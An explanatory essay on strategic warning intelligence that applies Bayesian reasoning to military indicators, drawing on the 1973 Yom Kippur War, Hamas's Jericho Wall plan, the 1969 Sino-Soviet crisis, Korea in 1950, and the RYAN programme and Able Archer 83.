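In 1972 President Sadat changed his strategy and decided to fight a limited war with the weapons he had, taking a small part of the Sinai peninsula under the protection of improved air defences. He hoped this would start a political process that would return the rest of the land Egypt had lost in 1967. Israeli military intelligence did not notice the change. Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, later said he had passed on information about the new strategy, which Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, denied. Either way, the analysts went on applying a theory that fitted Sadat's earlier plans.

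The theory also failed to allow for Sadat's correct calculation that an attack could bring the political result he wanted even if it failed militarily. Grabo thought Israel was largely right that Egypt could not defeat it, but wrong to believe that Egyptian forces could not cross the Suez Canal.

Once they had the theory, analysts found innocent explanations for the preparations they could see. Egypt had held exercises near the canal every year since the late 1960s, so Israelis expected a surge of troops there. According to Copple, Egypt reinforced this impression by announcing, about a week before the war, that it was mobilising reservists for the exercise, and then announcing that it had released 20,000 of them, which suggested that the exercise was winding down. Analysts took the Syrian reinforcements to be a precaution against an Israeli attack.

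Several weeks earlier, King Hussein of Jordan had also warned Prime Minister Golda Meir in person that Egypt and Syria were planning to attack. On the night of 4 October Israel intercepted news that the families of Soviet advisers were leaving Syria. Zeira later testified that this had troubled him because he had no clear explanation for it, but he did not abandon the theory.

Zeira had been counting on a different kind of direct evidence. Israel had secret eavesdropping equipment in Egypt, and he told the official inquiry after the war that he had regarded it as his insurance in case the analysts were wrong. Israel switched the equipment on for only a few hours in the days before the attack. Zeira's critics say that he refused to use it sooner because he thought war unlikely and did not want to risk losing it, which he denies. The equipment picked up nothing unusual, and Israel's leaders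 took this as another reason to believe the theory. They were treating a lack of information as a *negative indication*, an established finding that an enemy has not made an expected preparation, although a few hours of listening could not establish one.

On the night of 5 October, about twelve hours before the attack, Marwan met Zamir in London and told him that war was imminent. The planners had counted on four times as much warning. The government ordered a partial call-up of reserves on the morning of 6 October, though it had planned to do so at least two days before a war. It considered striking first but decided against it. Even then, the heads of military intelligence were not certain that war was coming. Shlomo Gazit, who replaced Zeira, later said that Israel's leaders had become dependent on Marwan and did not think war was imminent until he told them so.

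Some officers with less access to secret sources made better judgments. The intelligence staff of Israel's Northern Command studied the Syrian reinforcements, and the navy's intelligence staff followed changes in the Egyptian fleet. Both concluded that these were preparations for war. Neither had seen all the sensitive reports that reached headquarters, so they had to rely more on what the forces were doing. This somewhat supports Grabo's approach, although after a war has started it is easy to find somebody who was right.

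### The Jericho Wall plan, 2023

Fifty years later, Israel did not expect Hamas's attack from Gaza on 7 October 2023, even though Israeli intelligence had obtained a plan for such an operation, known as Jericho Wall. According to Copple, officials in military intelligence had dismissed the plan as "aspirational" more than a year before the attack. They believed that Hamas was incapable of the operation and would not attempt it because of how Israel was likely to respond. Copple's article covers the episode briefly and at second hand, so it is a better guide to the general reasoning than to who said what and when.

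The officials could reasonably distinguish between a plan and a decision, since an armed group may well write down an operation that it can't yet carry out. They dismissed this plan because they thought that Hamas lacked the ability and that fear of retaliation would deter it. Israel could judge Hamas's ability by watching its training and equipment. But deterrence depended on what Hamas thought it could gain, and Copple argues that Israeli intelligence did not take this into account or consider that Hamas might have a different idea of what was rational. American estimators had made much the same mistake about Soviet missiles in Cuba in September 1962.

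A group's captured plan can be valuable even if nobody has yet decided to use it, because it shows analysts what to look for. It is more specific than an ordinary indicator list, since it sets out how this particular group would carry out the operation. Analysts can check whether the group is acquiring the equipment and rehearsing the steps the plan requires. If it is, they have less reason to call the plan aspirational.

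### What a good source adds

These cases can largely be read as evidence against Israel's assumptions rather than against direct evidence, and a buildup can mislead just as badly. An Israeli analyst who judged only by the troops near the canal might have predicted war every year that Egypt held its exercise, and would have been wrong until 1973. The visible buildup in Cuba also misled the American estimators in 1962, and a Soviet official who knew of the missile decision and was willing to talk could have corrected them.

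A good source is especially useful for learning what a government wants from a war. Israeli analysts could have counted Egypt's aircraft accurately in 1973 without learning that Sadat no longer thought he needed more. If they had accepted a report of his new strategy, they could have stopped waiting for Egypt to acquire the weapons it lacked and paid more attention to preparations for a canal crossing. Sources can also report what condition an attack depends on, which is difficult to infer from troop positions.

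Direct evidence can also persuade leaders who have explained away all the other evidence. Marwan's warning led the Israeli government to call up reservists, which weeks of visible preparations had not done. But leaders can sometimes get the proof they want without a source inside the rival's government. Grabo argued that President Kennedy could not have confronted the Soviet Union over Cuba on the basis of an estimate, even a correct one, because he had to justify his actions to the American public and the rest of the world. He was able to act because he had photographs of missile sites, which were evidence of Soviet preparations rather than of a decision.

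Belmar's analysts should therefore take a report from inside Arda's cabinet very seriously, but ask how the source knows, how old the information is, and whether Arda's forces are doing what one would expect if the report were true. If the source says that ministers have decided to invade in June and the pontoons then start moving towards the river, each piece of evidence makes the other more credible. If Belmar has no source in the cabinet, its analysts should infer very little from the lack of a reported decision, because they would have no report whether or not the ministers had decided.

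## How much a preparation should change the estimate

Without a source in Arda's cabinet, Belmar's analysts have to judge Arda's intentions largely from its preparations, and some preparations should change their estimate much more than others. Grabo wanted analysts to ask how often a step had occurred in peacetime, including in crises that ended without fighting, and how likely it was to occur except in preparation for war. She thought that asking only whether a step was a likely preparation for war was not enough, because a great many steps would qualify in a crisis.

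Evidence is *diagnostic* when it is much more likely under one explanation than under its alternatives. Arda can't invade without moving troops to the river, but if it also moves them there for exercises, Belmar will sometimes see the same movement in a year without a war. The movement is then only moderately diagnostic. A call-up of civilian trucks could be more diagnostic, even if Arda might invade without one, provided that Arda hardly ever calls up trucks for anything else.

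Grabo used this reasoning against colleagues who said that all indicators are ambiguous. Some steps, such as full national mobilisation, almost never happen in peacetime, even for an exercise. She thought that just a few such steps should raise the odds of war considerably.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the size of the change. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, described CIA research on the rule in which he had taken part as an analyst. He thought it suited strategic warning because the analyst there compares two hypotheses, an imminent attack and no imminent attack. He used the form of the rule that works with odds:

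*later odds = earlier odds × likelihood ratio*

The odds of an attack are the probability that it will happen divided by the probability that it won't, so a probability of 10 per cent means odds of 1 to 9. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if an attack is intended, divided by the probability of the same evidence if no attack is intended.

The numbers in this example are invented. Belmar's analysts put the probability that Arda means to attack at 10 per cent, then see troops moving towards the river. They think the probability of seeing this is 0.9 if Arda means to attack and 0.3 if it does not. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.3, or 3, so the odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a probability of 25 per cent.

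A week later Arda calls up civilian trucks. The analysts put the probability of this at 0.6 if Arda means to attack and 0.05 if it does not, a ratio of 12. Multiplying the odds of an attack by 12 raises them from 1:3 to 4:1, and the estimate to 80 per cent. An attacker is less likely to call up trucks than to move troops, but the call-up changes the estimate more because a country that does not mean to attack would rarely call up trucks.

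An analyst who uses the rule assumes each hypothesis in turn and estimates how likely the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. Zlotnick thought this helped because the analyst does not have to keep defending an earlier opinion about whether war is coming. He also cited research suggesting that people are better at judging single pieces of evidence than at combining them. According to Grabo, university experiments found that people given several pieces of positive evidence reached higher probabilities with the rule than by intuition.

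The ratios are still opinions. Grabo reported the objection that an analyst who found the result uncomfortably high would lower his ratios until the result matched what he already felt.

### When one preparation follows from another

Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if the second one accounts for what the analysts already know. Suppose they took the 0.05 figure from months in which Arda's troops stayed in barracks. If Arda often needs civilian trucks to move a large force, even for an exercise, the chance of a peaceful call-up is higher once the troops are moving, perhaps 0.2. The call-up then has a ratio of 0.6 to 0.2, or 3, and the estimate rises from 25 to 50 per cent instead of 80. If Arda calls up trucks for *every* large movement, the call-up adds no information and the estimate should stay at 25 per cent.

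Zlotnick described a less obvious kind of dependence, using the example of a large country that threatens a small neighbour before invading it. "No invasion" can mean that the large country will apply heavy pressure or that it will leave its neighbour alone. By the time its troops move to the border, its threats, propaganda and military alerts have almost ruled out that it will leave its neighbour alone. A government applying heavy pressure is nearly as likely to move troops as one that intends to invade, so the ratio falls to about 1. Zlotnick thought this explained why evidence near the climax of a crisis often seems ambiguous at the time and obvious afterwards. Belmar would then learn more from steps that Arda would take to invade but not to threaten.

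### False reports and missing reports

Analysts usually learn of a preparation from a report, which may be wrong. Suppose Belmar always hears of a real truck call-up but also has a 10 per cent chance of receiving a false report when there has been none. The probability of a report is 0.64 if Arda means to attack and 0.145 if it does not. The ratio falls from 12 to about 4.4, and the estimate rises from 25 per cent to only about 60. Even a modest rate of false reports can greatly weaken evidence of a rare step, because many of the reports received in peacetime will be false.

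Analysts may also judge a report's accuracy by whether they already believe the hypothesis it supports. Zlotnick gave the example of Cuban refugees who reported in 1962 that they had seen objects resembling missiles. An analyst might doubt them mainly because he thought the Soviet Union would not be foolish enough to send missiles. His low starting estimate then counts twice, because he also uses it to dismiss evidence that should have raised it.

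The same arithmetic applies when no report arrives. Suppose Belmar puts the chance of an attack at 80 per cent and has no report of a further step, such as issuing live ammunition, that Arda always takes before an attack and never takes otherwise. If Belmar's analysts would detect the step only 20 per cent of the time, they would miss it before 80 per cent of attacks, so the ratio is 0.8 and the estimate falls only to 76 per cent. If they would detect it 90 per cent of the time, the ratio is 0.1 and the estimate falls to 29 per cent.

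In the second case Belmar nearly has a true negative indication. In the first it mostly lacks information, as Israel did after its few hours of eavesdropping in 1973. Grabo told analysts to distinguish the two and not to write "we have no evidence that" when they had little chance of getting the evidence. A field report of "mobilisation, negative" may mean very little. Headquarters needs to know which parts of the country the observers covered and whether they visited any reserve depots or induction stations.

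Failing to see a preparation lowers the estimate less if an attacker can skip the step or take it late. If Arda would issue the ammunition early enough to be seen before only half of its attacks, then seeing no issue lowers the estimate only from 80 to 69 per cent, even with a 90 per cent chance of detection.

### Fisk's experiment in 1969

In March 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops fought twice over Zhenbao, a disputed border island. According to CNA's *Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*, Moscow then turned to coercive diplomacy, including repeated proposals for talks, and the two sides fought several more battles in the following months. By August several American intelligence officers were warning that the Soviet Union would probably launch a major attack on China within a month.

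The CIA used the crisis to compare Bayesian and conventional estimates while the outcome was still unknown. Fisk described the experiment in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*. On 30 August six senior analysts from six CIA offices estimated the probability of a Soviet attack in September. Two said 20 per cent, and the others said 25, 35, 40 and 85 per cent.

Each week the analysts gave a new estimate by intuition, the conventional method. They also listed the events of the past week that had influenced them, which could include things that had not happened, such as a call-up of Soviet reservists. The organisers combined the lists and merged entries that described the same event, so that none would count twice, though Fisk admitted that keeping the events independent was sometimes difficult. Each analyst then estimated how likely it was that each event had really occurred, and how likely the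 event would be if an attack was coming and if no attack was coming. A version of Bayes' rule turned these answers into a second estimate, which became the starting point for the next week's calculation.

The Soviet Union did not attack. For five of the six analysts, the Bayesian estimates were always lower than the intuitive ones, and so closer to the outcome. The sixth analyst had started at 85 per cent, and his or her Bayesian estimates were always higher.

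This is weak evidence that the Bayesian method gives better warnings. All six analysts were forecasting the same event, so the experiment had only one outcome, and any method that lowered their estimates would have looked good. The experiment could not show whether the method would have raised their estimates before a real attack. Zlotnick had noticed that live tests in general have this problem, because next week usually resembles this week and researchers would need a great many tests to catch the few surprises that matter.

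Fisk also described the hypothesis variously as an attempt to destroy China's nuclear capabilities, a major offensive, a nuclear attack and a war. These events have different probabilities, so the analysts' answers may have varied partly because they understood the question differently.

The experiment was more useful for showing why the analysts disagreed. When the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, visited Peking in September, one analyst treated the visit as irrelevant and another as strong evidence against war. In ordinary discussion, analysts accused each other of overlooking facts, and nobody could check. The experiment produced a record of what each had considered and how much weight he had given it. Fisk thought this record was the method's clearest benefit, and declined to claim that the method gave better forecasts.

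Grabo came to a similar view. She valued breaking the problem into separate indications, and thought it did not really matter whether the result was 75 or 65 per cent. She was sceptical of tests on past crises, which could leave out the false and irrelevant reports that analysts had to deal with at the time. One such study gave odds of 3 to 1 in favour of a major Chinese intervention in Korea as of mid-November 1950. Grabo believed the best-informed warning analysts would have given odds as high as 5 to 1, but nobody had asked them for numbers, so this can't be checked.

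In the 1970s, the CIA continued to use Bayesian estimates for several possible conflicts, including renewed Sino-Soviet hostilities. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, an account of that work, presents the technique as a modest addition to traditional analysis.

### How often buildups have led to war

The analyst who started at 85 per cent would have needed evidence about 23 times more likely if no attack was coming than if one was to reach the 20 per cent at which two colleagues started. Analysts can narrow such differences by starting from a *base rate*, which is how often an outcome has followed in comparable past situations.

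The most obvious source on how often mobilisation leads to war is the Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, which covers cases from 1816 to 2014 in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. For the same period, *Summary Statistics of the Militarized Interstate Events (MIE) Data Set* (Gibler and Miller, 2023) reports 4,376 shows of force, 504 alerts and 327 mobilisations among about 28,000 events. These counts of actions do not show how many of the mobilisations led to war. Dividing the number of wars by the number of mobilisations would not give that share either, because one war can include many events.

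In *Mobilization Follies in International Relations*, Travlos (2019) tried to connect mobilisations to their outcomes, but found that neither the dispute data nor a separate collection on international crises recorded how long a mobilisation lasted, whether it was partial or full, or whether it came before the use of force. After searching case histories, he identified 54 mobilisations that might have been attempts to bargain and did not lead to war, and 16 that did.

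Travlos did not design his sample to measure how often mobilisation leads to war, so the proportion in it that did, 16 of 70 or 23 per cent, is not a reliable estimate of that rate. He collected all the peaceful cases he could find in the two datasets but drew most of the wars from a random sample. He also excluded mobilisations that came so soon before a war that they were probably preparations to fight, which are the cases a warning analyst would most want to count.

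His search still helps estimate the other half of the likelihood ratio, how often an attacker mobilises first. In 49 of his war cases a state mobilised only when the war began or later, compared with 41 in which it mobilised at least a day before. The early mobilisers included Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands, which mobilised in the Second World War to protect their neutrality, not to attack. Belmar could therefore get no warning if it waits for a general mobilisation, and a mobilisation by itself does not show which side intends to attack.

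*Revenge of the Experts* (Rao, 2026) provides the closest thing to a usable base rate, using International Crisis Behavior data since 1945. The data cover crises in which leaders perceived a serious threat, had limited time to respond and saw a real possibility of military hostilities. About 17 per cent of these crises reached full-scale war, and roughly another quarter involved serious clashes. Crises that began with a non-violent military move, such as a mobilisation or show of force, escalated to serious clashes or war about 19 per cent of the time. The figure was 23 per cent for crises that began with verbal, political or economic acts, and 61 per cent for those that began with violence.

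So a government that treated every threatening military move as proof of intent to attack would usually be wrong. In some of the peaceful cases, the side making the move may have intended to attack and held off only because the other side gave way. But the figure is not a test of Grabo's claim about *extraordinary* buildups, since it groups a brief naval demonstration with the mobilisation of a whole army. It also omits buildups that alarmed nobody. If Belmar had ignored Arda's troops until they crossed the river, the crisis would probably count as one that began with violence.

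Rao's figures depend on comparing crises with other crises. If he had counted every pair of countries in every year, the base rate of war would have been close to zero and almost any warning would have seemed exaggerated, because most pairs, such as Indonesia and Bolivia, have nothing to fight about.

Even a narrower group depends on how researchers define a case. *The Dyadic Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs) Dataset Version 3.0* (Maoz, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) treats two incidents more than six months apart as separate disputes. If Arda masses troops in March, sends them home and invades in November, the spring buildup may therefore count as a dispute that ended without war. When Maoz and colleagues researched each pair of opponents separately, their list agreed with two computer-generated lists on only 69 and 58 per cent of cases. Democracies were less likely to go to war with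 each other in the researched list, but the computer-generated lists showed no such effect.

Researchers also disagree about which cases belong in the data. *Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data* would remove 373 disputes, almost 15 per cent of the total, for not meeting the original project's criteria. *Do Not Select on Fatal Conflicts* describes another group of doubtful cases, in which countries that wanted to join the United Nations declared war under Allied pressure but mostly took no military action.

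Belmar's analysts would also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Rao's 19 per cent already assumes that a military move started the crisis. If they began with that figure and then multiplied the odds by 3 for the troop movement that started this crisis, they would get 41 per cent without having learned anything new.

Arda's own history is the closest comparison, but it may contain only a few buildups. Suppose there have been four, and none led to war. Even if one buildup in five led to war, four in a row would end peacefully about 40 per cent of the time, so this record would not rule out a substantial risk.

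Belmar's analysts could instead try several reasonable starting estimates and see whether their advice changes. Suppose they would recommend calling up reserves if the final estimate were above 50 per cent. With ratios of 3 for the troops and 12 for the trucks, a starting estimate of 5 per cent rises to 65 per cent and one of 20 per cent rises to 90 per cent, so they would recommend the call-up in both cases. If the ratio for the trucks is only 3, the results are 32 and 69 per cent, and the advice depends on which past cases they chose for comparison.

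## Military preparations that point to attack

Grabo thought that real preparations for war always include some steps that governments hardly ever take otherwise. Armies rehearse parts of a war plan in exercises, often on a small scale, but almost never the whole plan at full strength. An army about to fight must also do the expensive and disruptive things it leaves out of exercises, such as taking trucks from farms at harvest time.

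Analysts can recognise these steps only if they have studied the rival's rules beforehand, since officers usually do what their training and regulations prescribe. Suppose Arda's published service law lets the army keep reservists for three months in peacetime. If the army keeps them for four, Belmar's analysts have some reason to suspect that ministers have secretly approved a wartime decree. An analyst who had never read the law would not know that the extra month was significant.

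### Mobilisation, supplies and medicine

No government could hide a full national mobilisation, but a partial call-up is more common and much harder to see. Grabo reported that American intelligence was often more likely to notice one submarine moving than half a million men joining the army of a closed country. When North Vietnam expanded its army in the mid-1960s, order-of-battle analysts accepted only a very small increase because they had no specific evidence of new units. Warning analysts, who had read Hanoi's public appeals for recruits, argued that the armed forces might have doubled, and a year later the agencies accepted that they had doubled.

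Supply is often more revealing than troop numbers. An army sent to a border only as a threat needs food and some fuel, but it doesn't need weeks of ammunition, spare bridges or crews to repair bombed railways. Few countries keep enough military transport for a large operation, so the army takes trucks and railway wagons from civilians, who notice the loss. Grabo listed shortages of meat, fuel and freight wagons among the most common signs. Chinese troop movements in the summer and autumn of 1950 disrupted ordinary freight so badly that several reports of the disruption reached the United States. Some supplies also indicate the kind of attack. Landing craft suggest an attack from the sea, and the pontoons that Arda sent to the river suggest a crossing.

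Stockpiling supplies often takes longer than moving troops. Analysts who see combat divisions in place but no attack may conclude that the rival's leaders are hesitating, when their commanders are only waiting for fuel. In August 1968, for example, Soviet supplies were still moving up after the divisions that would invade Czechoslovakia were mostly in position.

Japan's correct judgment of Soviet readiness in 1945 rested largely on supply traffic. According to Grabo, Japanese intelligence officers had estimated that the Soviet Union would have to devote the Trans-Siberian Railway to military shipments for at least 100 days before it could attack in Manchuria. By late July they saw that the heavy traffic consisted almost entirely of supplies and rear-service troops, and they inferred that the combat forces had already arrived. They therefore thought an attack possible from 1 August, a week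 before it came.

Analysts could estimate from rail traffic when the Soviet Union would be able to attack, because so much of the buildup depended on one railway whose capacity they could work out. They had to judge from other evidence whether it would attack. The timing would be harder to estimate for a rival with many roads and well-filled forward depots.

Medical support may differ more between peace and war than any other kind of supply, because an army needs far more surgeons and blood in battle than in barracks. Before an attack, analysts might see field hospitals moving forward, doctors being called up, heavy purchases of drugs abroad and a sudden increase in blood collection. This is why reports of Russian blood supplies near Ukraine drew attention in early 2022. A large order of anti-malarial drugs might even suggest where the troops are going. Some of Grabo's colleagues thought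 that analysts had neglected medical preparations. An army could also rehearse some of these preparations, so a field hospital is weaker evidence of an attack than the blood to stock it.

### Alerts, commanders and wartime headquarters

Armed forces test their alert procedures often but rarely bring everyone to full readiness. The American alert scale runs from DEFCON 5, the everyday condition, to DEFCON 1, which would mean a national emergency. Each step requires specific measures, so analysts who know a rival's scale can look for those measures. A general alert at the top of the scale is strong evidence that a government thinks war is near. It is weaker evidence that the government means to start one, because a country that expects an attack would also alert its forces.

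The attention of senior commanders is a less precise sign of a coming attack. Before going to war, the general staff will at least review its plan and will probably have to change it, which means long hours, extra officers and many messages. Grabo called it a myth that states have plans ready for every contingency and could go to war without further thought. But large exercises also occupy senior officers, so analysts have to judge whether the activity is unusual even for an exercise.

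Changes in command can be more telling. In peacetime many armies divide the country into administrative districts, which train recruits and maintain barracks. If a district becomes a field army, or staffs across the country move into their wartime headquarters, the army is organising itself to fight. Grabo put both changes on her list of the most specific indicators, just below obtaining the attack order or the plan. The list also included releasing normally tightly controlled chemical or nuclear weapons to commanders, laying mines in the approaches to harbours, and assigning interpreters or prisoner interrogators to front-line units. Other entries were removing border populations or military families, greatly increasing reconnaissance of likely targets, sudden and extraordinary camouflage, and active deception.

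Her claim that such steps "can only be interpreted as preparations for offensive action" is too strong, because a government that feared invasion might well mine its own harbours, clear its border villages and open its spare command posts. It would also want interrogators at the front, since it would expect to take prisoners. These steps indicate that a country expects war, but several of them are much weaker evidence that it plans to attack.

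### Training and defensive measures

Indicator lists often include both unusually intense training and a sudden halt in training, which are consistent because they occur at different times. Troops have to practise before an attack, and they can rehearse for a specific target. North Vietnamese units, for example, used sand tables (scale models of the ground) to rehearse attacks on particular targets in South Vietnam and Laos. Training may come weeks, months or even years before a war, and may show only that an army wants to be prepared.

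In the last weeks before an attack, normal training usually stops. Commanders recall units from distant ranges, ground aircraft for maintenance and save fuel. The rival then looks calmer than usual to an observer who is counting activity. Grabo therefore thought that remarks such as "things look pretty quiet" could be dangerously misleading.

An exercise already under way is mild evidence *against* an immediate attack, because the troops and supplies taking part are less ready for anything else. But analysts must first be sure that it is an exercise. Many armies hold exercises well back from the border, so one held where an attack would start, as Egypt's was in 1973, deserves more suspicion.

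Defensive measures are just as ambiguous. Arda might place anti-aircraft guns around its capital because it fears Belmar, or because it is about to attack and expects Belmar to retaliate. Grabo advised analysts to look at the offensive forces. The guns are probably part of a plan of attack if these forces are growing beyond what the area could reasonably need for its defence, and probably defensive if the forces are not growing. She also considered how urgently a country takes defensive measures. China showed little interest in civil defence in the summer of 1950, then took hurried measures shortly before it intervened in Korea.

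The Chinese example is weaker than she suggests. A hostile army was advancing towards China's border that autumn, and a government with no intention of intervening might also have started digging shelters. Her rule works better because it requires analysts to compare the two kinds of preparation. They still have to decide how large a force a frightened government could reasonably want, and the rule helps little if the rival's offensive weapons are always in place, as nuclear missiles are.

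### How strict standards delayed warning in 1950

Even a movement that strongly points to attack is useless if an agency's rules keep it out of the reports. Order-of-battle analysts add a unit to their records, or move it on their maps, only when they have good evidence of its identity, strength and location. They would rather be late than have to retract a mistake. This caution does little harm in peacetime, although some records stay wrong for years.

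Soon after American forces entered the Korean War in June 1950, reports began to arrive that troops were moving north through China. By late July it was clear that a substantial part of the Fourth Field Army, one of China's main formations, had left the south. In August some sources described troop trains running day and night. Nobody could say how many of the troops had reached Manchuria, which borders Korea, and how many had stopped on the way, perhaps for an assault on Taiwan.

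Warning analysts wanted to report a probable major buildup in Manchuria, but the order-of-battle analysts said they had too little evidence to list any units as having moved there. The order-of-battle analysts kept the warning reports from placing any of the Fourth Field Army in Manchuria until the end of August, and then vetoed the phrase "major elements". Around 1 October they accepted that parts of six of its armies were there. Grabo estimated that their criteria had delayed warning by at least six weeks.

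This account comes only from Grabo, who worked on the warning side of the dispute. The strict analysts had reasons for their caution, because the reports conflicted and Taiwan was a plausible destination for the troops. The delay also may not have changed the outcome. The agencies accepted the buildup almost two months before the main Chinese offensive, and American commanders advanced anyway. Grabo only asked whether accepting it earlier might have left them better prepared.

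The same dispute arose over Hungary in 1956. Romania barred Western officials from railway centres north of Bucharest while several sources reported Soviet troop trains heading north-west. Warning analysts thought this was enough evidence to conclude that Soviet troops from the Odessa district were probably on their way to Hungary. Order-of-battle analysts did not accept that conclusion until someone identified a division from that district by number, about six months later.

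Grabo wanted to keep the strict rules but have supervisors prevent the people who applied them from vetoing everyone else's reports. In August 1950, an agency working this way could have accurately told its readers that large numbers of troops were moving north, that some had probably reached Manchuria, and that it had not identified them.

### RYAN: looking for preparations that did not exist

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union applied the indicator method to the United States and its allies, which were not preparing to attack. The KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, ran a programme to detect preparations for a surprise Western nuclear strike. It was called RYAN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, dates the KGB's work with East German intelligence on detecting such preparations from 1981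 to 1989.

KGB officers abroad received a list of tasks in February 1983. According to Unredacted (2014), the blog of a Washington archive of declassified documents, they were to assess the stocks in blood banks, find likely shelters, and watch nuclear decision-makers, military sites and the heads of churches and banks. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer, supplied the list. Only its first page has appeared in facsimile, and readers depend on an English translation for the rest, but KGB annual reports and East European archives have helped to support his account. Officers in London also had to report changes in the number of lit windows in official buildings and in the price paid for blood, the Nuclear Museum recounts, although British donors were not paid.

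Blood is a sensible thing to watch, as Grabo's list of medical signs suggests, but Moscow had chosen a measure that could not work in Britain. Officers there had little reason to point this out. An office tends to find signs of war when it is told to look for them and gets no credit for reporting their absence. Gordievsky said later that he had never believed in the threat, and that the London office ignored the requests until it realised Moscow was serious. It then sent reports that he thought might have fed the alarm.

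The East German security service, the Stasi, made its own catalogue of indicators. Its *Report on Development and Achieved State of Work Regarding Early Recognition* (1986) counted 292, of which Stasi sources covered 226. Proposed additions included vaccine production beyond any medical need, prominent Westerners missing booked trips, and companies moving out of West Berlin. Some entries treated a change in either direction as an indicator, such as a fall or rise in travel between West Germany and West Berlin. One entry covered Western intelligence services keeping to their usual routine when other events should have made them busier.

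Some signs on such a long list will appear in any month. If each of the 226 covered signs had, hypothetically, a 5 per cent chance of appearing in a quiet month, the Stasi would see about eleven of them with no attack in preparation. Its officers knew that they needed a record of normal activity for comparison, and in 1986 they were still trying to pick out "key indicators" that would be less ambiguous. They also admitted that they had no reliable way to check on Western strategic nuclear forces, which would have had to carry out the attack.

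*Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records a KGB general's warning against being misled by a large number of Western measures. The general said that about a third of Western nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so leaders who decided on a surprise attack would not need to take every step on the list of preparations. He wanted to cut the list to the indispensable steps and use it only where spies could not obtain documents on the decision itself.

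### Able Archer 83

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters practised the release of nuclear weapons. The Soviet air forces reacted in a way Western intelligence had not seen during earlier exercises. Leonard Perroots, then intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, later described the reaction in a memorandum reproduced in the *Editorial Note* on the episode in the State Department's documentary history. On the evening of 2 November, fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert, with orders to arm one squadron in each regiment and hold it at thirty minutes' readiness. If every regiment complied, at least 108 aircraft were involved. A report that reached Perroots in December described preparations in the Soviet 4th Air Army for the immediate use of nuclear weapons.

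Soviet units also stopped normal flying, and Western warning staff missed it. The first two quiet days ran into a weekend, and the Monday was the holiday for the Russian Revolution, so the halt always had an innocent explanation. Analysts raised a warning only around 9 November, when photographs showed fully armed fighters on alert at an East German base. By then the halt, the kind of lull Grabo had told analysts to distrust, had lasted a week.

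Perroots advised his commander not to raise the alert level of American aircraft. He later said he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known everything he learned afterwards. A precautionary American alert would have given Soviet analysts a real preparation to find among the simulated ones.

The Able Archer exercise included several apparent signs of preparation for war. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) describes new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, a move of commands to their alternate war headquarters, and aircraft that taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. In the larger series of exercises that included Able Archer, 170 flights carried 19,000 American soldiers to Europe in radio silence. A Soviet analyst using Grabo's list of the most specific indicators could have checked off wartime headquarters,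 and perhaps the release of nuclear weapons, but would have been wrong to treat either as evidence of a coming attack. It would have been better to ask whether NATO was also building up the ground forces and supplies for a long war, although even the lack of such a buildup might not have reassured a government that feared a sudden missile strike.

In May 1984, American estimators judged from the Soviet reaction that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. They argued that Moscow would have alerted more than selected air units if it had expected an attack. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews intelligence work, severely criticised them. After more than 75 interviews, it concluded that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". It complained that the estimators had explained away contrary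 facts and had never specified what precautions they would have expected a frightened Soviet Union to take. The second criticism is sound, because without such a statement nobody could tell whether a limited alert was evidence that Soviet leaders were unafraid. The board conceded that it relied on information the estimators had not had, much of it from Gordievsky, who defected in 1985.

Historians still disagree about the danger. Jones and colleagues treat the board's report as the strongest evidence that the scare was real, partly because its investigators had access to all the American intelligence files. Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn’t* (2020), draws on archives from the Soviet side to argue that Soviet leaders never believed Able Archer concealed an attack and never considered striking first. He quotes Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader in 1983, as saying in 1981 that the Americans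 were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. He says RYAN was still a research project during the exercise. Colom Piella, in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?* (2024), also argues that RYAN was not yet operating and that there was no nuclear crisis. Torigian, in *Article Review 1024* (2021), finds Miles persuasive and treats the affair as a warning against inferring Soviet beliefs from American files.

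The East German records support Miles on RYAN. Wolf noted that the KGB created a division to run the programme only in July 1984, eight months after the exercise, and had earmarked 300 posts for it. So RYAN probably did not trigger the air alert. But the evidence for the alert does not depend on RYAN, and Gordievsky, the main source on the programme, knew nothing about the alert. The order of the alert and the exercise is also uncertain. Perroots remembered that the exercise began on 3 November, while Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) uses an air force report written at the time to reject the dates of 2 to 11 November given elsewhere. If the exercise began later, the alert may have come well before it.

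There is good evidence that part of the Soviet air forces took unusual precautions, but much weaker evidence that Soviet leaders expected an attack. The State Department historians' *Editorial Note* also concludes that the reason for the reaction remains unclear.

Other Soviet measures of the period pose a different problem for the indicator method. In the spring of 1984 the Soviet army kept back the trucks it normally lent for the harvest, a step analysts had last seen before the invasion of Czechoslovakia. It also disrupted its usual rotation of troops in central Europe. CIA and warning officials later thought that such steps, taken together, made Soviet forces less vulnerable to surprise. American estimators had correctly judged that the Soviet Union was not about to attack, even though it was taking some expensive steps that had once preceded an invasion.

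### What satellites and open sources can see

Grabo observed that improved technical collection worked best on large formations with heavy equipment in open country. It was less reliable for small or lightly equipped units, in forests and mountains, and in bad weather. Journalists and private researchers can now also count vehicles, tents and bridging equipment in commercial satellite images, and radar satellites can image the ground through cloud. The passenger who saw Arda's pontoons might post a video of them today, and the markings on the wagons might help identify the unit.

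Frequent pictures of the same places can also help establish a negative indication, for instance that Arda's bridging equipment is still in its depot every morning. A single two-week-old picture could not show this.

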